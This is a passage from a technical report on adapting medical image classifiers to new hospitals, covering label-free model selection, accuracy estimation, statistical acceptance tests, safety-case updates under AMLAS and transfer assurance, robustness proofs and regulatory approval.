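Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test on medical images in *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*. They studied seven transfers between collections, five for detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans and two for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. They used ten algorithms in all, nine for each transfer, which gave the 1,350 candidates calculated above. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity.

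| How the model was chosen | Average over seven transfers |
|---|---|
| Target labels | 90.8% |
| New agreement rule | 84.5% |
| DEV-N, a variant of DEV | 81.5% |
| DEV | 80.9% |
| Source risk | 80.7% |
| InfoMax | 79.8% |

The agreement rule combines 13 label-free scores:

1. Within each algorithm, each score nominates its favourite checkpoint, giving 9 × 13 = 117 nominations.
2. For each target case, average the probabilities from the nominated checkpoints and take the more likely class as the reference answer.
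3. Score all 1,350 candidates by how often they match the reference, giving both classes equal weight.
4. Choose the candidate that matches it best.

This rule beat all the individual scores in the table on five of the seven transfers. Its weakness is that it rewards agreement with the majority. If a new scanner causes most candidates to classify healthy lungs as having pneumonia, the reference will contain the same mistake, and a candidate that avoids it will get a lower score.

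The 90.8% accuracy also overstates how well the model would do on new patients. Xiong and colleagues set aside no separate test cases, so they used the same labels to choose the best of 1,350 candidates and to measure its accuracy. Part of the gap between 84.5% and 90.8% is therefore due to luck.

*How Far from Clinical Deployment?* (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 11 transfers and over 80,000 trained checkpoints. The best candidate for each transfer averaged 84.5% accuracy, while the candidate picked by the best score for that transfer averaged 78.2%. Knowing which score to use for each transfer also requires target labels. On one transfer between two types of eye scan, the same score had a rank correlation with accuracy of 0.88 for one algorithm's checkpoints and −0.42 for another's, so it tended to rank the second algorithm's worse checkpoints higher.

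Some of the selected checkpoints were less accurate than a model that had not been adapted. In one brain-scan transfer, selecting with InfoMax gave 76.2% accuracy among one algorithm's checkpoints, but 84.2% among those of the source-only model. Averaging the predictions of many selected checkpoints gave 78.0% accuracy overall, about the same as selecting with the best single score. On one X-ray transfer, however, averaging reached only 55.1%, compared with 74.9% for the checkpoint selected with the best single score.

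The most encouraging result comes from *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026), which ranked six large chest X-ray models across three moves between hospitals, with rank correlations of up to 0.943. For six models, a correlation of 0.943 means that one neighbouring pair was in the wrong order. But choosing among six quite different models is much easier than choosing among 1,350 checkpoints, many of them nearly identical.

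A hospital with no labels can use these scores to discard poor candidates, but it has no sound basis for trusting the one that scores best. Choosing with even a few labels works better. When Xiong and colleagues chose the checkpoint that did best on 25 labelled brain scans, or on 5% of the cases in the other collections, the average rose to 79.5%.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

A label-free score only has to rank candidate models. Other methods are meant to estimate a single model's accuracy in the target environment. The obvious estimate, the model's average confidence, tends to be too high, especially in new environments.

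Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC). On labelled source cases, it finds a threshold t such that

share of source cases with confidence below t = source error rate.

The estimated target error is then the share of target cases with confidence below the same t. Suppose the invented classifier is wrong on 10% of source films and its confidence is below 0.62 on 10% of source films, so t is 0.62. If its confidence is below 0.62 on 14% of the new hospital's films, ATC estimates an error rate of 14% there.

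Garg and colleagues compared ATC with average confidence and with how often two separately trained models disagree. The table gives the average difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points.

| Target data | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs of the ImageNet classes | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Land use from satellites | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
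| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Animals, same kinds as in training | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Animals, new kinds | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new kinds | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC was the most accurate in every row, but its estimates were off by 11 to 18 points when the classes contained kinds of animal or object missing from training. It also fails if a shift causes the model to make confident mistakes. If the new scanner makes healthy lungs look clearly ill, the share of doubtful films may stay at 10% while the true error rises to 18%.

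No cleverer formula can remove this limitation. Garg and colleagues proved that source data and unlabelled target data determine a model's target accuracy only if the assumptions about the shift also determine the right label for each kind of target case. The invented hospital shows why. At the source, half of the flagged films and 1.2% of the unflagged ones were errors. If these proportions still hold, as they would under covariate shift with nothing but the flag to describe a film, a flag rate of 34% implies an error rate of

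0.34 × 50% + 0.66 × 1.2% = 17.8%.

Under label shift, the same flag rate implies an error rate of 10%, so no estimator can be right in both cases.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) measured how often pairs of networks from large collections gave the same answer, at the source and at the target. When target agreement was plotted against source agreement, the points often lay close to a straight line. In those cases, target accuracy plotted against source accuracy lay close to nearly the same line. Engineers can therefore fit the line from agreement, which needs no target labels, and use it to convert a model's source accuracy into an estimate of its target accuracy. The estimate assumes that accuracy follows the line, which engineers can partly check by seeing whether the agreement points lie close to one.

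The lines are straight only after a transformation called the probit, Φ⁻¹, which converts a share into a position on a normal curve. For satellite images of land use, the agreement line was

Φ⁻¹(target) = 0.954 × Φ⁻¹(source) − 0.121.

For a network with 60% accuracy at the source, this gives an estimated target accuracy of 54.8%. The line fitted with target labels gives 53.1%, so the estimate is 1.7 points too high.

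The average error was at most 2% where the points formed a line. They did not form one on the tumour slides from WILDS, where the fitted line explained only 23% of the variation in agreement and networks with the same source accuracy had very different accuracies at the new hospital. Engineers can at least see from the poor fit that they should not trust the estimate there, but this is the collection that best represents moving a model between hospitals. The method also needs many networks, typically more than 150 in these experiments, and Baek and colleagues trained them on source data without adapting them.

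Overall accuracy is often the wrong quantity to estimate. Where 10% of patients are ill, a model that labels every patient healthy is 90% accurate. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues write in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) that networks trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about the common class and underconfident about the rare one. Correcting the confidence for both classes by the same amount can make the estimates for individual classes worse. Their tool, MOVAL, corrects each class separately and can estimate sensitivity. They report 43% less estimation error than earlier methods on real-world classification tasks, mainly for changes in how the data were acquired.

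In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026), average confidence also generally became a less accurate estimate of performance as the mix of predicted classes moved away from its starting point. An alternative based on optimal transport was more stable, with most errors below 0.1. That may be enough to notice a failing radar, but a hospital deciding whether sensitivity is 0.85 or 0.90 needs a more precise estimate.

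### An acceptance test with labels

An acceptance test uses labelled target cases to check whether the model meets a requirement set in advance. Suppose a hospital requires a sensitivity of at least 0.85, with 95% confidence. It takes a random sample of films, establishes each diagnosis without looking at the model's answer, and counts how many of the ill patients the model finds.

Finding 85 out of 100 is not enough, because a model with a true sensitivity of 0.80 could easily do that by luck. The exact lower bound, which accounts for luck, is the sensitivity at which a result at least as good as the observed one would have a probability of 5%. The bound is about 0.86 for 92 out of 100, so the model passes, and about 0.84 for 90, so it fails. A result of 91 also narrowly fails, because a model with a sensitivity of exactly 0.85 would find 91 or more in 5.5% of samples.

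These bounds put the whole 5% on one side. Many statistical programs report a two-sided interval instead, with 2.5% on each side. Its lower end for 92 out of 100 is 0.848, so the pass mark would be 93. The hospital has to choose one convention before it sees the results.

Finding 100 ill patients takes about 500 labelled films if 20% of patients are ill, and about 1,000 if 10% are. The hospital doesn't know its rate yet, so it should base its plan on the number of ill patients it needs.

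The test protects patients from a poor model, but a small test also rejects many good ones. The table shows the pass mark for different numbers of ill patients and how often each of two acceptable models would pass.

| Ill patients in the test | Number the model must find | Passes if true sensitivity is 0.90 | Passes if true sensitivity is 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 19 | 14% | 38% |
| 30 | 29 | 18% | 55% |
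| 50 | 47 | 25% | 76% |
| 100 | 92 | 32% | 94% |
| 300 | 266 | 81% | over 99% |

An adapted model that fully restored the original sensitivity of 0.90 would therefore fail the 100-patient test about two times in three. To give such a model a good chance of passing, the hospital would need about 300 ill patients, or 1,500 films if 20% come from ill patients. Failing the test with 100 patients means only that the evidence is too weak to accept the model, not that the model is bad.

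Sensitivity cannot be the only requirement, because a model that flags every film finds every ill patient. The same 500 films include about 400 healthy patients, enough to measure the false-positive rate. If the scanner had doubled that rate to 0.20, the unadapted model would wrongly flag about 80 healthy patients, and the 95% upper bound on the rate would be about 0.24. The hospital should run the unadapted model on the same films too, because adaptation adds risk without benefit if the adapted model does no better.

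### Rare failures and subgroups

Some failures are too serious to tolerate even occasionally, such as missing a collapsed lung. If a model handles n such cases without a failure, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on its failure rate of about 3/n. It follows from asking which failure rate p would leave a 5% chance of seeing no failures:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 500 cases with no failures, the true failure rate could still be 0.6%. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a failure. Only cases where the failure could occur count toward that total, so 3,000 healthy patients provide no evidence about whether the model misses collapsed lungs.

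Overall results can also hide poor performance in a subgroup. Suppose the model finds 92 of 100 ill patients, including 73 of the 75 with films from fixed machines but only 19 of the 25 (76%) with films from portable ones. It passes overall but does much worse on patients with portable films, who are often the sickest.

Applying the full requirement to each subgroup takes many more labels. In a subgroup with only 25 ill patients, the model would have to find every one to pass, and a model with a true sensitivity of 0.90 would do so only 7% of the time. The hospital should therefore choose a few important subgroups in advance, such as portable films or young children, and collect extra ill patients from each. For the others, it can report the results with their margins of error and look for large drops in performance.

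Whether testing several subgroups requires a statistical correction depends on the decision. If the model has to pass in every subgroup, no correction is needed, because a model that is too weak in one of them still has at most a 5% chance of being accepted. But if analysts search ten subgroups for any significant difference, they have about a 40% chance of finding one by luck, assuming the tests are independent.

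### New errors in the adapted model

Two models with the same sensitivity can miss different patients. Suppose the source-only model finds 90 of 100 ill patients and the adapted one finds 92:

| | Adapted model finds | Adapted model misses |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only model finds | 85 | 5 |
| Source-only model misses | 7 | 3 |

The adapted model finds two more patients overall, but it misses five whom the old model would have found. Someone should look at those five films. If they all show small shadows behind the heart, adaptation has probably made the model worse at detecting such shadows, and doctors who trusted the old model on these films need to know. Only a case-by-case comparison reveals this damage, as with the test-time methods that gave slightly worse results on many heart scans.

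These numbers also don't show that the adapted model is better. The models differ on 12 ill patients. One is right on seven and the other on five, a split that could easily arise by chance. McNemar's test makes this comparison, using only the cases where one model is right and the other is wrong.

The same idea can save labels. When two models give the same yes-or-no answer, they are either both right or both wrong, so only their disagreements affect which has the lower error rate. Suppose they disagree on 80 of 1,000 films. Radiologists label only those 80 and find that the adapted model is right on 60 and the source-only model on 20. The adapted model therefore makes 40 fewer errors, and its error rate on the 1,000 films is exactly 4 percentage points lower. This comparison cannot replace the acceptance test, because it doesn't measure either model's total error.

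### Separate labels for choosing and accepting

A hospital that picks the best of many candidates on a set of labelled films cannot use the same result as its acceptance test. Suppose it has 20 candidates, each with a true sensitivity of exactly 0.85. One candidate tested alone has a 2.7% chance of finding at least 92 of 100 ill patients. If the candidates' errors were independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 would reach that mark is

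1 − (1 − 0.027)²⁰ ≈ 0.42.

Candidates from the same training run make similar errors, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 2.7%. The chosen model's result is partly due to luck, which will not carry over to new patients.

The safest procedure is to choose the model on one set of patients, fix its weights and cut-off, and then test it once on different patients. Any label that influenced the model counts as used, including labels for fine-tuning, recalibration or setting the cut-off. If the hospital needs all its labels for both choosing and testing, it can raise the pass mark instead. With 20 candidates, dividing the 5% risk by 20 raises the pass mark from 92 to 95 out of 100.

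A failed test creates the same problem. If engineers study the films the model missed, adapt it again and retest it on those films, the second result is not independent evidence. The patients' diagnoses do not depend on the model, so the old test films can still be used to train the next version or compare it with the last, but the test for accepting that version needs new films.

### Saving labels

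Active selection reduces the labels needed for choosing. CODA, the method that Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, works as follows:

1. Combine all the candidates' predictions into a provisional label for each case.
2. Use these labels to estimate how often each candidate confuses one class with another, and from that the probability that each candidate is the best.
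3. Find the case whose true label would be expected to reduce the uncertainty about the best candidate the most, and ask an expert to label it.
4. Update the estimates and repeat.

CODA tends to request labels for films on which the candidates disagree, because labelling a film on which they all agree does little to show which is best. In 26 selection tasks with images and text, it found a model within 1% of the best accuracy with fewer than 25 labels more than half of the time, and with fewer than 100 more than 80% of the time. If most candidates make the same mistake, the provisional labels will contain it too, though expert labels can gradually correct it.

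The invented hospital might therefore need only a few dozen labels to choose its model. It could not add those labels to the acceptance test, because CODA picks the cases that best separate the candidate models, and the error rate on those cases differs from the rate on ordinary ones.

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of a random sample by combining it with predictions for many unlabelled cases. To estimate the share of patients who are ill, write f for the model's answer and y for the true diagnosis, each 0 or 1:

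estimate = average of f over all the unlabelled films + average of (y − f) over the labelled films.

The second term corrects the model's bias. If the model flags 34% of 500 labelled films but only 30% of those patients are ill, it overestimates by 4 percentage points. If it also flags 34% of 10,000 unlabelled films, the corrected estimate is 34% − 4% = 30%.

This helps more when the model is more accurate. Under the label-shift explanation, with 30% of patients ill and a 10% error rate, the standard error falls from 2.0 percentage points with the labels alone to 1.5. Achieving the same reduction with labels alone would take almost twice as many. Under the scanner explanation, with 20% of patients ill and an 18% error rate, the standard error rises slightly, from 1.8 to 1.9 points. The estimate is still correct on average, but the predictions are too inaccurate to make it more precise.

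The same formula can estimate a model's error rate if f predicts whether each of the model's answers is wrong. ATC provides such predictions, and the formula uses the labelled films to correct for their errors. Sensitivity is harder to estimate because the hospital doesn't know which unlabelled patients are ill.

Methods that assume more can give narrower intervals. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) compared prediction-powered inference with a statistical model of how a language model makes errors. In three simulated settings, the statistical model's 95% intervals had average widths of 0.14, 0.24 and 0.23, compared with 0.19, 0.34 and 0.43 for prediction-powered inference. But the simulated data followed the statistical model's assumptions exactly, and prediction-powered inference doesn't need those assumptions. Without any labels, the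 statistical model overestimated the share of positive cases by 0.30 when the language model was systematically wrong. The hospital adapted its model because it could not be sure how the old one was failing, so the wider interval is usually the better choice for an acceptance decision.

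## Updating the safety case

A passed acceptance test is only one piece of evidence in a safety case. The hospital also has to argue that the test measured the right thing, that the films represented its patients, and that its computers run the same model the engineers tested. Engineers wrote most of these arguments for the source hospital, and some no longer hold when the model or its surroundings change.

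### What the six AMLAS stages produce

Engineers usually draw a safety case as a tree. In the Goal Structuring Notation, a standard format, the top of the tree is a claim such as "the classifier meets its safety requirements at this hospital". Narrower claims support this one, and evidence such as test results supports the narrower claims. Notes beside the claims record their context and assumptions. If an assumption becomes false, the claim that relies on it may no longer hold, even if all the evidence under that claim is accurate.

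AMLAS is the University of York's method for building such a tree for a learned component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set it out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) updated it in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, using a car's stop-sign detector as their example. Researchers have applied AMLAS to a system that recommends sepsis treatment, and Hawkins and others have applied it to a satellite-based wildfire alarm. These uses show that engineers can follow the method, but do not show whether it prevents accidents.

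AMLAS begins with scoping, in which engineers describe the system, its environment and the hazards the model could contribute to. For a cancer-screening system, Hawkins and colleagues want this description to list the permitted types of X-ray machine and to record how far a doctor checks each result independently. Moving a system to a new hospital can invalidate both entries. If radiologists read every film at the source hospital but only the flagged ones at the target, a missed case of pneumonia becomes much more dangerous, even with the same weights. New weights seldom affect the scope, unless they introduce a kind of error that nobody had considered. Such errors can also be discovered during use. Paterson and colleagues mention a prostate cancer system that could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the tissue, a hazard missing from the original analysis.

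The requirements stage turns hazards into numerical targets. The stop-sign detector has to find a sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of one, and report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames. These targets depend on the car's speed, its brakes and how many stop signs it meets per 1,000 miles, so a city with more signs may need stricter targets. The invented hospital's target also depends on its environment, because a required sensitivity of 0.85 allows 15 missed patients per 1,000 films when 10% of patients are ill, but 30 when 20% are ill. Changing the model's weights can affect whether it meets a target, but doesn't change what the target should be.

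In the data stage, engineers check that the data are relevant, complete, accurately labelled and balanced. All four can fail at a new site:

- Anyone who uses data from American hospitals for a British system has to explain how patients, policies and equipment differ. In the stop-sign example, the images come from Germany, so engineers have to remove signs that British roads don't have.
- A classifier for 43 road signs, with seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, has 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations to cover. One more kind of weather adds 2,408.
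- Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which a retinal model's error rate fell by 30% when specialists' labels came from adjudication instead of a majority vote. Moving to a hospital with a different labelling standard could change the measured performance just as easily.
- A training set with enough examples of each disease at one hospital may have too few for another, where a rarer disease is common.

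New weights leave the records of the old data intact, but any data used for adaptation need the same checks.

The model-learning stage produces the model, a log of the developers' decisions and the results of their own tests. Paterson and colleagues suggest starting the stop-sign detector from a network trained for an autonomous truck, because the two vehicles see similar scenes. That similarity is a reason to reuse the truck's weights, but not its test results. After retraining, the developers' earlier test results and their reasons for preferring one candidate model to another no longer apply. A new environment can also make the original design unsuitable, for example if the new site needs faster answers.

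In verification, engineers independent of the developers test the model on data that the developers have not seen. They include difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog. Changing the model's weights invalidates these results. If only the environment changes, the results still hold for the old conditions but may not apply to the new ones.

The last stage, deployment, covers the model's hardware, software and monitoring. A car's computer might run the detector with a lightweight library that stores each weight less precisely, so engineers have to repeat the verification tests on that computer. Paterson and colleagues require this stage for the first installation and every update. A hospital that runs the same weights with different image-processing software would also have to repeat the stage.

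### Transfer assurance

Going through all six stages after every change is expensive. In *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2023), Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues propose repeating only the parts that a change affects. The name comes from transfer learning, in which engineers keep much of a trained network fixed and retrain the rest. The process has three stages:

1. Initial development. Engineers build the model and its safety case with AMLAS. They then go through the evidence, assumptions, context and justifications, and ask which changes in the world would make the argument invalid. For each such change, they decide what to measure, which sensor to use and what result should trigger a response.
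2. Change analysis. After a trigger, or when developers want to improve the model, people work out which parts of the safety case the change affects and record their reasoning in a change impact report. They may be able to avoid retraining by restricting where the system operates. If not, they plan the retraining and the new assurance work together, so that the retraining disturbs as little of the safety case as possible.
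3. Redevelopment. Engineers retrain the model, repeat the relevant AMLAS activities, and update the safety case and the monitors. The system then returns to use until the next trigger.

For example, the safety case for a speech recogniser gives "adult voices" as the context of its training data, so engineers add a monitor that detects other voices. If a child speaks, there is no assurance that the recogniser meets its requirements, however well it seems to work.

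Another example is an object classifier with an accuracy of 0.87. Its safety case assumes that the system meets the object once every 10 hours of operation. At that rate, the classifier would make a mistake about once every 77 hours (10/0.13). If encounters became twice as common, mistakes would come about every 38 hours with no change in accuracy. Picardi and colleagues therefore suggest counting the classifier's predictions to detect a change in the encounter rate. As with the invented hospital's flag rate, a rise in this count can trigger a response, but finding its cause requires labels.

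The part of the proposal that could save the most work is also the least developed. Engineers who discover a new subclass of object would have to justify how they collect and label the new examples, but Picardi and colleagues suggest that the old data and the frozen parts of the network may not need new assurance work. They admit that they have no strategy yet for partly assuring a model trained incrementally. They also found no guidance on when to collect new data, label subclasses or restrict the system's use.

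Freezing part of a network doesn't by itself preserve evidence about its answers. If engineers retrain only the last layer, the features stay the same but any diagnosis can change. If they retrain only the first layers, which worked best for the tumour slides, the later layers keep their weights but receive different inputs. This is an inference from how networks calculate, but it suggests that the word "frozen" is misleading when it describes behaviour rather than weights.

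In 2025, Paterson and colleagues in the York group still listed continuous assurance as future work. They called it an open question how to develop monitoring that keeps requirements and verification evidence valid throughout a system's life.

### Tracing the effects of a change

Picardi and colleagues expect people to carry out the impact analysis, but software can help them find the relevant evidence. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng, Doan and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool designed for automated vehicles that carry goods in factories. A vehicle that is safe on one shop floor may not be safe on another with narrower corridors or a higher operating speed.

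Engineers tag each piece of evidence and each assumption with terms such as "braking distance" and store them in a database. Where they can, they also rewrite the evidence as a formula or a measurable quantity. For example, the original safety case might treat a false alarm as a nuisance rather than a danger, because whatever is following the vehicle will have room to stop. The formula would state that the follower's distance from the vehicle must be at least the follower's maximum braking distance. Suppose that followers keep 3 metres away and need 2 metres to stop. If a smoother floor increases the stopping distance to 3.5 metres, engineers can search for "braking distance" to find the assumption and use the formula to see that it is now false.

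The next step depends on how much of the safety case still holds. If all the evidence is still valid, engineers just update the stored values, though Cheng and colleagues note that gaps in the argument may justify repeating some tests. If some evidence is no longer valid, engineers try to restore it, perhaps by collecting more data. If the argument no longer fits the system, they have to rewrite the argument, as they would if a model that drew boxes around objects had to label every pixel instead.

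Cheng and colleagues built a prototype but did not measure how many affected items it finds or misses. The method suits claims about braking distances, which follow from physics, but a claim such as "these films represent the hospital's patients" is harder to write as a formula.

Fraunhofer IESE's *ODD Change Management* starts from the operational design domain (ODD) instead. Engineers link each element of the ODD to the hazards, requirements and tests that depend on it, and an algorithm then lists what needs attention when an element changes. The method is intended for enlarging a small ODD or moving a system to another region, such as from Japan to Europe, or another field, such as from a warehouse to public roads. Different places can be compared through shared concepts such as "humans at risk", which could cover both warehouse workers and pedestrians. Fraunhofer IESE sells consultancy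 based on this work and gives no figures for the effort it saves.

Rabe, a doctoral researcher, proposes a similar link to training data in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* (2026). He describes an ODD as a set of scenarios and matches each scenario to recorded examples of it. After the ODD changes, scenarios with too few examples show where to collect more data. He has not yet done the main evaluation.

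Other tools select which checks to rerun. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024) gives an example in which a new requirement affects four claims directly and five indirectly. The software always rechecks the four direct claims, and rechecks the five indirect ones only if those results have changed. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes an earlier method that marks each part of a safety case "reuse", "recheck" or "revise".

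All these tools depend on links that somebody has recorded. For example, if nobody has recorded how the archive stores images, a search of the safety case will not reveal a problem like the reversed emergency films at Mount Sinai.

### A prototype that retrains itself

In *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023) tried to automate the whole cycle for the US Navy, which wants to track aircraft carrier decks by camera. Their design monitors a group of image classifiers, retrains them on incoming data and predicts whether they will keep meeting their requirements. New weights replace the old ones only if they meet the safety and performance standards and the old ones either fail those standards or perform worse. The design can require a human supervisor to approve the replacement, but operators can switch this requirement off.

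The tests used rotated digits instead of ships. A network trained on 80 images of digits turned by up to 10 degrees correctly classified every test image turned by 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22% of those turned by 90 to 120 degrees. Guessing would get about 10% right.

Goodman and colleagues then let the system retrain as the digits turned further. In one set of trials, the angle changed too quickly for retraining to make a significant difference. In the other, the angle changed more slowly, and retraining improved accuracy and extended the range of usable angles, at least when the system replaced its old training data quickly. Each set had only three runs.

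The system can't measure its accuracy on live images because they have no labels, so it relies on confidence and similar scores. These scores were correlated with accuracy in the tests, but the system could still miss mistakes made with high confidence. Goodman and colleagues left tests of prediction and certification for future work. The prototype therefore provides some evidence for monitoring and retraining, but none that a computer can renew a safety case.

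### When a proof survives new weights

Some safety cases contain mathematical proofs as well as tests. A local robustness proof shows that no change to an input, up to a stated size, alters the classifier's answer. For example, it might show that the classifier will still flag a particular film if no pixel changes by more than 0.06.

The proof covers one set of weights, but its result sometimes extends to another. Suppose it shows that the film's score stays at least m above the cut-off under every permitted change to the pixels. If the new weights lower the score by less than m under each of those changes, the model still flags the film.

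This is easiest to check when engineers retrain only the last layer. The score, before its conversion to a probability, is a weighted sum of the features, Σ vⱼzⱼ. If every feature zⱼ lies between 0 and 1, then

change in score ≤ Σ |Δvⱼ|,

where Δvⱼ is the change in weight j. With 2,048 features and a change of 0.0001 in each weight, the score can move by at most 0.2, so a proof with m = 1 still holds. With a change of 0.001 the limit is 2.0, and the old proof no longer settles the question. The actual movement is usually much smaller because increases and decreases partly cancel, but a proof has to cover the worst case. If the earlier layers change too, the limit has to account for every layer after them and often becomes too loose to use.

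Otherwise, engineers have to run the verification software again. Reusing parts of the old proof can make this faster. In 2023, Shubham Ugare and colleagues presented IVAN, a tool that divides a difficult proof into smaller cases and records which divisions worked for the original network. On slightly modified networks, it was on average 2.4 times as fast as starting again for image classifiers, and 3.8 times as fast for aircraft collision-avoidance networks. IVAN still has to check the modified network, because the old conclusion does not carry over. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a similar approach for whole safety cases, in which engineers reopen the claims that a change affects and run the automated checks again.

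A proof can be irrelevant to a new site even if the model's weights stay the same. It remains true of the source film, but the target's films may differ from that film by far more than the proof's limit of 0.06 per pixel. Hawkins and colleagues make the same point about rain, which a limit on pixel changes does not describe. Some methods therefore model a real condition directly. In an illustration by Paterson and colleagues, a stop-sign detector meets its requirement until fog reaches a level of 0.5. This would support using the detector in a new city only if the fog there stayed below that level and the model of fog was realistic.

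Paterson and colleagues write that robustness proofs also cannot yet handle networks as large as many of those used in industry. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes severe scaling problems for large pretrained models too, and recommends concentrating proofs on the parts of a system whose correct behaviour engineers can specify.

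### Which evidence to keep

Neither AMLAS nor transfer assurance lists the evidence that remains valid after each kind of adaptation. The table below is the author's inference from the AMLAS stages and from how each method changes the model. It covers only the effects of adaptation. After a move, the hospital also has to recheck the environment, the requirements and the relevance of the data, and every case in the table requires an acceptance test on local labelled films.

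| Adaptation | Evidence the hospital can usually keep | Evidence it has to redo or add |
|---|---|---|
| Output correction for label shift | Records of training; the network's original scores and ranking of patients; proofs about those scores | The estimated rate of illness; evidence that only label shift has occurred; accuracy of the corrected probabilities |
| New cut-off | The same records, scores and ranking; source error rates, recalculated at the new cut-off | Local sensitivity and false-positive rate; proofs about flags, unless their margin covers the change |
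| New normalisation statistics | Records of the original training; tests of software that the change does not touch | All accuracy and robustness results; a check of the films that supplied the statistics |
| Adapter | Records of the original training; all the old evidence for use with the adapter removed | All accuracy and robustness results with the adapter in place; checks of its training data; a test that removing it restores the old model |
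| Full retraining | Hazard analysis, if the model's role is unchanged; old test films and labels that played no part in the retraining | Data, learning, verification and deployment evidence |
| Live updating | Hazard analysis; evidence for the original model as a fallback | Tests of the update rule on long sequences of cases; limits on updates; a test of the return to the original model |

The number of changed weights is a poor guide to how much work the safety case needs. Updating the normalisation statistics changes no learned weights, but it can change the model's answer for any film. An adapter may contain only 2% as many parameters as the full network, but the adapted model needs the same accuracy tests as a fully retrained one. An adapter does make it easier to go back, because the old model and its evidence remain available.

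The existing methods are least suited to live updating. AMLAS focuses on models that engineers train before use, and Picardi and colleagues consider only offline retraining. In both cases engineers can verify a finished model, which they cannot do when the model changes continually.

Whichever row applies, the hospital should record which model version each result belongs to. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends dating all evidence, linking it to earlier versions and comparing the safety of each new version with the last. But an adapted model that performs as well as the old one at the new hospital may still be unacceptable, because the old one was failing there.

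### How much to repeat after a small change

Picardi and colleagues want assurance work to be proportionate to the size of the change, because systems need updates as conditions change and a full reassessment each time makes those updates slow and costly. A hospital might then keep using a faulty model because approving a better one takes too long. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots, also favours a graded response. Under it, every safety-relevant change gets an impact analysis. A minor change may then need only targeted tests, while a change to the system's core behaviour may need a new evaluation of the whole system.

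It is hard to know which changes are minor. Picardi and colleagues themselves warn that even a small change in the training data may affect a network in ways nobody can predict. Experiments on adaptation support the warning. Changing 0.19% of a road-scene network's weights made its results worse on most night images, and fine-tuning a language model on the same data with a different random seed moved its rate of compliance with unsafe requests from 73% to 82%.

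This objection is strong for evidence about the model's answers, such as its sensitivity, its performance in subgroups and its robustness. The hospital should measure all of these again after any change to the network, however small. The objection is much weaker for the rest of the safety case, because new weights don't change what happens to a patient whose pneumonia goes undetected, or how radiologists labelled the old films. If the network had started to miss small shadows behind the heart, testing it on more films might reveal this, but studying those two questions again wouldn't.

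The tests can be easy to repeat. Labelling 1,500 films takes radiologists a long time, but the hospital can reuse the labelled films to test a new model, as long as the films have not influenced that model. Running the model on them takes little computing.

There is less support for skipping tests on the grounds that part of a network stayed the same. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of models that predict how an environment will respond to actions, distinguishes adapting a system from deciding whether an earlier safety claim still applies to it. It describes methods that update only the component responsible for a problem, but notes that these methods do not show that the updated system keeps every property of the old one. It also finds little direct evidence for automatic recertification. If the hypothetical hospital retrains only the first layers to deal with its new scanner,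 it can use the frozen layers to decide where to look for new errors, but it still has to test the whole network.

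## Getting approval in medicine, in aviation and under EU law

Even if an adapted model passes every test, its maker may need a regulator's permission before anyone can use it. Much of the evidence in the safety case can support the application, but the rules differ by industry and country. The table summarizes the rules for American medical devices and European aviation, and those in the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that covers many industries. Road vehicles have their own approval rules.

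| | US medical devices | European aviation | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the approval cover? | A product for a stated use | The design of an aircraft or its equipment, including software | A high-risk AI system for a stated purpose |
| Which changes need new approval? | Changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless an authorised plan covers them | All design changes, though approved companies can sign off minor ones themselves | Unplanned changes that affect compliance or alter the purpose |
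| What can the maker agree in advance? | Specific changes and the tests that each must pass | Very little for a retrained model | Changes described in the first assessment |
| Can the model keep learning in use? | In principle, within limits | Not under the current guidance | Yes, within limits set in advance |

### What the FDA authorises

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a product, not its use at a particular hospital. Makers of the riskiest devices have to show that the devices are safe and effective. Makers of many other devices use a route called 510(k), which requires them to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the FDA has cleared the invented classifier for chest X-rays of adults, a second hospital with a compatible X-ray machine can install it without asking the FDA, even if it then flags 34% of films instead of 18%.

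The maker does need to make a new submission to the FDA if it changes the model in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and retraining often could. The rules therefore allow a hospital to install an unchanged model that may work badly there, but often require a new submission for the retraining that might fix it.

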